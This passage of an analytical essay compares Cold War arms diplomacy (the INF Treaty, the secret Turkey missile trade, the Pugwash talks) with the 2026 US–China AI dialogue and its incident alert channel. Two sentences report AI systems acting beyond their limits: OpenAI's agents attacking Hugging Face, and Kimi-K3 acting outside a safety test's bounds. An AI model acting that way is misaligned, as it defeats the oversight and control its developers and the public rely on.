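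Soviet leaders could have feared an eventual American attack without expecting one that week. In 1981, two years before Reagan's "evil empire" speech, their intelligence services had begun a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes, and in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which could have weakened the Soviet ability to retaliate. These programs alone gave Soviet leaders reason for alarm, but the phrase "evil empire" could still have made it harder for Soviet officials to argue that the weapons were defensive.

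### A softer president and a slow reply

Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them without going soft. On 16 January 1984 he gave a televised speech about the two countries' common interests. In it he quoted Kennedy's American University speech and imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding plenty to talk about.

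Moscow did not respond as it had in 1963. Two days later Gromyko accused the administration of thinking in terms of war. Reagan was running for re-election that year, so Soviet officials could easily dismiss the speech as campaigning. In August he joked into a microphone that he had outlawed Russia and would begin bombing in five minutes, and the recording leaked.

The contrast with Kennedy is some evidence that reassurance works more slowly when a leader has a hawkish record, as with the suspicious listener in the earlier example, who needed two friendly gestures before cooperating. But Kennedy had also stopped nuclear testing in the atmosphere and announced talks that both governments already wanted. Reagan's speech came with no comparable concession, and new American missiles were still arriving in Europe. Andropov was also dying, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was in poor health.

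Gromyko met Reagan at the White House in September 1984, and in January 1985 the two governments agreed to start new arms talks. Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March. He and Reagan met in Geneva in November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in October 1986, in Reykjavik, and came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory and Reagan refused. According to the American record, Reagan said he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that conceding would damage him badly at home.

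Reagan's specific public promise to pursue the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) helped prevent agreement at Reykjavik on the most ambitious arms deal the United States and the Soviet Union ever discussed, while his "evil empire" rhetoric was not an obstacle. This fits the survey evidence that explicit commitments are harder to abandon than vague ones. However, Reagan also believed in SDI and might have refused to limit it even if he had never mentioned it in public.

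In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles include limits on SDI. On 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country sent inspectors to monitor the other.

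Some of Reagan's old supporters were furious about the INF Treaty. Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", and conservative groups ran advertisements comparing him with Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Nixon and Henry Kissinger had warned before the signing that such a deal could leave Western Europe exposed to larger Soviet armies. They objected to the policy, and would have done so under any president. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988.

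On May 31, 1988, four days after the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan whether he still thought he was in an evil empire. Reagan said no, and that he had been talking about another time and another era. He and Gorbachev had signed the treaty the previous December, and Gorbachev had not required him to retract the phrase first.

### Peace through strength

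Reagan's admirers make a good case that his toughness produced the INF Treaty. When he proposed the zero option in 1981, the Soviets had already deployed missiles and NATO was only planning to, so Soviet leaders had little reason to trade. They tried to stop the deployment by encouraging protests in Western Europe and threatening to leave the talks. NATO deployed the missiles anyway. The Soviets walked out but agreed to return a little over a year later, before Gorbachev took power. They eventually accepted roughly what Reagan had first offered and gave up more than twice as many missiles as he did. Gorbachev later described the Pershing IIs as a pistol held to the Soviet Union's head, so he had a strong reason to want them removed.

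The same record helped Reagan at home. Senators who might have suspected Carter of giving something away could hardly say that about a president who had spent years building up the armed forces. Nitze, who had done much to defeat SALT II, worked on arms control for Reagan and supported the INF Treaty. He also had a substantive reason to change sides, since SALT II had mostly capped Soviet missiles, while the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy some of them.

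Most of this is an argument for deploying missiles and keeping an offer open, and rhetoric has a smaller part in it. Harsh descriptions of the Soviet Union may have helped persuade voters and allied governments to accept the deployments, though the freeze vote in the House suggests they didn't persuade everyone. Soviet dissidents have said the "evil empire" speech encouraged them, which mattered for other reasons but didn't bring Moscow back to negotiations.

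The other explanation is that Gorbachev and Reagan's change of tone mattered more. Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same American missiles and would not accept the zero option. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons so he could reform a stagnating economy. He accepted unequal cuts and allowed foreign inspectors into missile bases, which Khrushchev had refused to do in 1963. He also regarded his predecessors' SS-20 deployment as a mistake, so he was more willing to give the missiles up. A different leader might have answered American pressure with more missiles, as Dobrynin says the hard-liners wanted to do.

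Reagan had to change too. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer dates Reagan's softer policy to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, so it can't have been a response to him. Gorbachev found a president who was willing to meet him and seemed to mean what he said about abolishing nuclear weapons. That would have helped Gorbachev, who had to persuade his generals that the United States wouldn't exploit his concessions.

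These explanations are compatible. The Pershing II missiles gave Moscow something to gain from a deal, Gorbachev decided to make one, and Reagan's change of tone probably made that decision less risky for him. The main disagreement is about whether Reagan's earlier harshness was necessary, and there is no way to know how Moscow would have responded to the missiles without it. Carter was gentler than Reagan in some ways and got less from Moscow, but that doesn't settle the question because he was dealing with Brezhnev rather than Gorbachev.

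### Missiles are easier to count

Three episodes can't show how often hawkish rhetoric prevents an agreement. People remember them because they ended in a famous treaty or failure. A president whose own rhetoric kept him from proposing a treaty would have left historians much less to study. The explanations could also fit almost any result. If the Senate had rejected the INF Treaty, people could easily have blamed Reagan's "evil empire" rhetoric.

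The Cold War agreements also concerned objects and explosions that governments could detect. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and radioactive debris revealed tests in the atmosphere. Under the INF Treaty, a single banned missile was proof of cheating. Even so, disputes over inspections blocked a complete test ban for five years. An AI slowdown would be harder to verify, because governments would have to find out what a rival's data centres were computing as well as how many chips they contained.

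This could make rhetoric more harmful for AI than it was for missiles, because governments would have to rely more on their judgement of each other's intentions. A hotline needs much less checking, and Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs ten days after the American University speech, before the test ban talks had started.

Satellite photographs also disproved Kennedy's claim of a missile gap, by showing officials that the Soviet missiles weren't there. Photographs couldn't disprove a politician's claim that China is about to overtake the United States in AI, so such a claim could last much longer than Kennedy's did, whether or not it was true.

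## Private diplomacy and unofficial dialogues

A leader who backs down in private doesn't have to explain a public reversal. In the earlier bargaining example, the two leaders would each have lost 12 at home by signing, and they had only 20 to share, so they reached no agreement. If nobody at home had found out about the deal, they would have avoided those losses and could have divided all 20. Secrecy might therefore undo some of the damage from hawkish rhetoric. Unofficial talks between experts might also help, because the experts have made no promises to voters and can't sign anything.

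Most models of audience costs imply that leaders should threaten each other in public, because a private threat is easy to drop and therefore less credible. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, added that the leader who receives the threat also has a domestic audience. That leader may be able to give in to a private threat unnoticed, and so avoid the humiliation of giving in to a public one.

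Suppose government A demands something worth 4 to government B and threatens a war in which B would lose 10. If the threat is a bluff, B loses nothing by refusing. If the threat is private, B should concede when the chance that it is genuine is above 40%, because B would then lose more than 4 on average by refusing. If the threat is public, B would also lose support worth 3 by conceding, so it should concede only when that chance is above 70%.

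Making a threat public might make it more believable, say by raising the perceived chance that it will be carried out from 50% to 75%. But both the public and private threats succeed in this example, because the private one needs less credibility to work. Similarly, Kurizaki's main result is that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

Kurizaki illustrates the model with the dispute over the Alaska-Canada border. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt privately let British leaders know that he was ready to take the disputed land by force if a tribunal didn't support the American claim. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the Americans, and London could present the result as a legal ruling, though Canadians were still furious.

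Private messages also seem more believable than older models imply. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* describes an experiment with 1,203 Americans in which public and private threats both made a country look more likely to stand firm, and public threats had only a small advantage. Katagiri and Min analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They found that private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, and that Soviet actions affected it most. Officials hear so many public statements that they struggle to tell which ones matter.

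### The missiles in Turkey

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, but that the president couldn't say so in public. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, and the only American concession he could mention was a promise not to invade Cuba. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

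President Kennedy had good reasons to hide the trade. Congressional elections were ten days away, and NATO allies might have concluded that Washington would bargain away their defences. Most of the advisers who met daily to manage the crisis didn't know about it. When Khrushchev sent a letter that spelled out the bargain, Robert Kennedy handed it back. According to Dobrynin's report to Moscow, he said such a letter could ruin his career if it became public.

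The secret offer may not have been necessary. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded from Soviet records that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he heard about it. But Kennedy didn't know that when he made the offer, and secrecy allowed him to make it.

Because the missile trade was secret, the public learned the wrong lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, that firmness alone had resolved it. In December 1962 two journalists friendly with Kennedy published an article in which an unnamed official accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich". Stevenson had suggested trading missile bases, and Kennedy had then made roughly that trade. McGeorge Bundy, one of the few advisers who knew about it, later admitted that they had misled their colleagues, successors and allies into thinking that standing firm had been enough.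 American participants did not openly acknowledge the trade until the late 1980s. Khrushchev couldn't defend himself by revealing what he had won, and Cuba was among his colleagues' complaints when they removed him in 1964.

A secret concession leaves hawkish rhetoric unchallenged and may even strengthen it. If the US government quietly relaxed some chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, Americans would see only the restraint and might conclude that toughness had produced it. The next president who wanted a bargain would then find it harder to defend one.

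Many AI agreements would also be impossible to hide. Two governments could keep a hotline secret, although they would have little reason to. A verified slowdown would involve thousands of employees, foreign inspectors and probably new laws. Leaders could negotiate it privately and announce it afterwards, as Richard Nixon did with his visit to China, which Henry Kissinger had arranged on a secret trip in July 1971. They would avoid having to defend failed proposals, but would still risk a political backlash for signing. According to an event report from Tufts University, if secrecy lasts too long, people at home may feel blindsided by the terms, and ratification can falter. Opponents can also leak details, true or false, to wreck the talks.

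Eric Min, who studied the Berlin documents with Azusa Katagiri, thinks talks that start between top leaders are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing. The US–China talks on AI in 2026 centred on three meetings between presidents, with television cameras at each.

### Pugwash and Dartmouth

Track-two dialogue means talks between experts or former officials of rival countries who do not negotiate for their governments. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, introduced the term in 1981, but the practice is older. The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The Dartmouth Conference of prominent American and Soviet citizens first met in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire.

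Pugwash had a traceable effect on the Soviet position in the test ban talks, where inspections were the main obstacle. At a conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed putting sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory. These "black boxes" would help distinguish earthquakes from underground explosions, so the Americans would need fewer inspections. In December Khrushchev offered to accept three of them on Soviet soil. The offer didn't end the dispute over inspections, which the 1963 treaty left unresolved.

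The Dartmouth Conference contributed mainly through one of its founders, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In April 1963 Khrushchev told Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections a year because he believed the Americans would settle for three. He felt foolish when they then asked for eight. Cousins passed this on to Kennedy and urged him to make a fresh start, and some of his suggestions appeared in Kennedy's American University speech that June. Much of this comes from Cousins's own account, which gives him a large role.

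The misunderstanding over inspections had come from private talks. Khrushchev said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned a low number to a Soviet diplomat, and Dean denied it. Neither government could check, because they had no agreed record of the conversation. Private talks let leaders speak more freely, but listeners can still interpret what is said to fit their own hopes.

The stronger example of unofficial influence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists argued that such defences made the arms race worse, because each country would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. Most of their Soviet colleagues thought it absurd to object to a purely defensive weapon, and as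 late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Lyndon Johnson much the same. But some of the Soviet scientists changed their minds after further meetings, and they advised their own government. Within a few years Moscow was negotiating limits. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these contacts with much of the change.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the ABM Treaty. The United States had decided to build its own missile defences and had better technology, while the Soviet system around Moscow worked poorly. Soviet leaders might have turned against missile defence without any help from the scientists, who may have mattered most by giving officials a respectable argument for a change that already suited them. The Dartmouth meetings also took up arms control, but their effect on the treaty is harder to trace.

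Hostile rhetoric did not stop these meetings. The Dartmouth group was in session in Massachusetts when Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, and the participants chose to carry on.

### Unofficial talks about AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest equivalent to Pugwash. They bring together leading computer scientists and governance experts from China and the West, including two winners of the Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. The group issued a statement after each of its first four meetings:

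| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most powerful models, shutdown of any system that crosses agreed red lines, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines: no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers |
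| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between countries on preparing for AI emergencies, evidence from developers that their models are safe, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers before deployment, red lines that countries can verify, and investment in systems that are safe by design |

The statements became more practical over time. The first called for global coordination in general terms, while the third and fourth dealt with how one country could check on another. They also show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on limits to AI development that their governments have never discussed in public. But the organisers invite people who already worry about AI, so the agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists think. Nobody is responsible for enforcing the red lines. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face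 in July 2026, they came close to doing what the Beijing statement forbids, and no international body could do anything about it.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary of AI terms to help the two countries understand each other. A shared vocabulary would matter in an emergency, because an alert about "loss of control" would be of little use if each government understood the phrase differently. The Center for American Progress cites the researcher Zilan Qian's observation that Chinese speakers use the phrase in many different senses.

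AI companies have taken part in unofficial talks too. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the White House and the Chinese government. Anthropic could do this quietly while it was becoming known for its hard line on China.

### Whether officials listened

It is difficult to find an official AI policy that clearly came from these dialogues. There are three candidates:

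- **Human control of nuclear weapons.** Experts had discussed AI in nuclear command for years before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use these weapons. But the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so American officials didn't need the idea from a dialogue.
- **The AI incident channel.** The Venice statement called for emergency agreements, and Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre proposed named emergency contacts. Hotlines are an old idea, though, and the summer's incidents gave both governments an obvious reason to want one.
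- **Xi's language.** In September 2026 Xi said that AI should always be under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noticed that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before. But Xi had already said this at the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and the phrase is too common to trace to anyone.

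No published document shows an official in either country adopting a policy from one of the AI dialogues. That isn't strong evidence against influence, because historians needed decades and access to Soviet archives to reconstruct the history of the ABM Treaty. The dialogues have at least produced people who have thought about the details. When Washington proposed an alert system in September, Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre said within a day that it would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

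Experts in unofficial dialogues can speak freely because they have no authority, but for the same reason their agreements bind nobody. Their access to power can also end suddenly, and Americans who knew Biden's officials lost most of theirs in January 2025. Chinese participants often work for state institutions and may be repeating an official position, so Americans who offer personal opinions may mistake the replies for personal opinions too.

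Participants can also come under suspicion at home. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee portrayed the Pugwash conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda, and Bernie Sanders faced milder suspicion after his panel with Chinese scientists. Hawkish rhetoric could do real damage by discouraging people who hope to serve in government from attending unofficial meetings. The pressure on China specialists described earlier might lead them to stay away to protect their careers, which would leave the meetings with people no president will consult.

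### The September 2026 agreement

The official talks in September 2026 began badly. In late August the state broadcaster CCTV attacked Anthropic in a post that many analysts took as a signal of Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the post called on both governments to distinguish genuine security threats from mere competition. It also said the United States should show that any rules applied to its own companies before asking China to accept them. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on the same day three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models by distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably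 aware of them. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, still met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing had pressed for years to reopen the issue. Xinhua called the talks candid and constructive but didn't mention the American proposal.

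China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The 2024 talks in Geneva had instead involved diplomats and science officials. Trade negotiators may be good at making deals but less prepared to discuss how an AI system could escape control.

President Donald Trump spent the rest of the week attacking AI regulation. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify it. On 24 September, hours before he stood beside Xi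 at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." He said China held the same position and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice.

Two days later both governments announced an agreement to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

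The gap Roytburg saw that week between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy is smaller than it looks. Bessent told reporters about the proposal on the day he made it, so he wasn't using secrecy to escape a public commitment. Trump had rejected global control of AI and new guardrails, and an alert line between two countries involves neither. The agreement was therefore consistent with his rhetoric, much as the earlier evidence on vague positions would predict. Similarly, at home, the administration was reviewing powerful models before release while Trump was dismissing calls for regulation. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls that review scheme only nominally voluntary.

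### Whether anyone will answer

An alert channel is useful only if both governments use it. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined to take a call. In both cases, contact failed at a moment of anger, when an alert channel would matter most.

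Reporting an AI incident would also mean admitting an embarrassing failure to a rival. If American officials expect Beijing to use the admission in its propaganda, or Chinese officials expect Washington to use it to justify sanctions, they may not report the incident. Hostile rhetoric gives both governments reason to expect such responses, so it could discourage reporting even if it doesn't prevent an agreement. But both countries will probably have failures to report. The German Marshall Fund notes that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had also acted outside the intended limits of a safety test.

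Sun argues that the channel depends only on both governments accepting that they share certain weaknesses, not on trust. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a hotline needs very little trust.

### The November round

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported by ChinaTechNews. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge. He also said that nobody should have illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China (2026)* points out that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

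There is no public sign that a separate November round took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked when it would happen and who would attend, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 17 November the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, a caption on Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the date of the next dialogue.

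Bessent had said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count it as the round. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, farming and Iran. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the presidents agreed AI should not be allowed to launch major military actions without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may be the same promise.

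If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It limits a dangerous use of AI, and the two governments made it while competing openly. But "major" is undefined, and a human who approves an AI system's recommendation in a few seconds arguably counts as involved. Neither government has described a way to check that the other complies.

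In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When Bessent announced the military agreement in an interview, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He added that the competition had nothing to do with the promise about military decisions, and he seems to be right, at least for a promise of that kind.

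### What stayed off the table

Neither harsh public language nor hostile acts prevented narrow agreements in September and November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China was also proposing its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader.

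Chip controls stayed out of the AI talks from the start, and nothing agreed so far limits how fast either country develops AI. Hawkish rhetoric may be partly responsible. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset, and its wish to widen its lead, as the main problem. An administration that has promised to win would also find it awkward to loosen chip controls or slow development as part of a deal. But Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. If his speeches express what he really wants, the main obstacle is that preference rather than the rhetoric, and private talks wouldn't remove it.

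Bessent's reason for ruling out a pause would be easier to test. He said the Chinese wouldn't pause, but there is no public record of either government asking the other. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress had urged the American delegation to ask directly whether China was open to slowing the most dangerous AI development. Asking privately would have carried little risk, because neither government would have had to acknowledge the question or defend the answer in public. The Americans may have asked in New York or Shenzhen without disclosing it.
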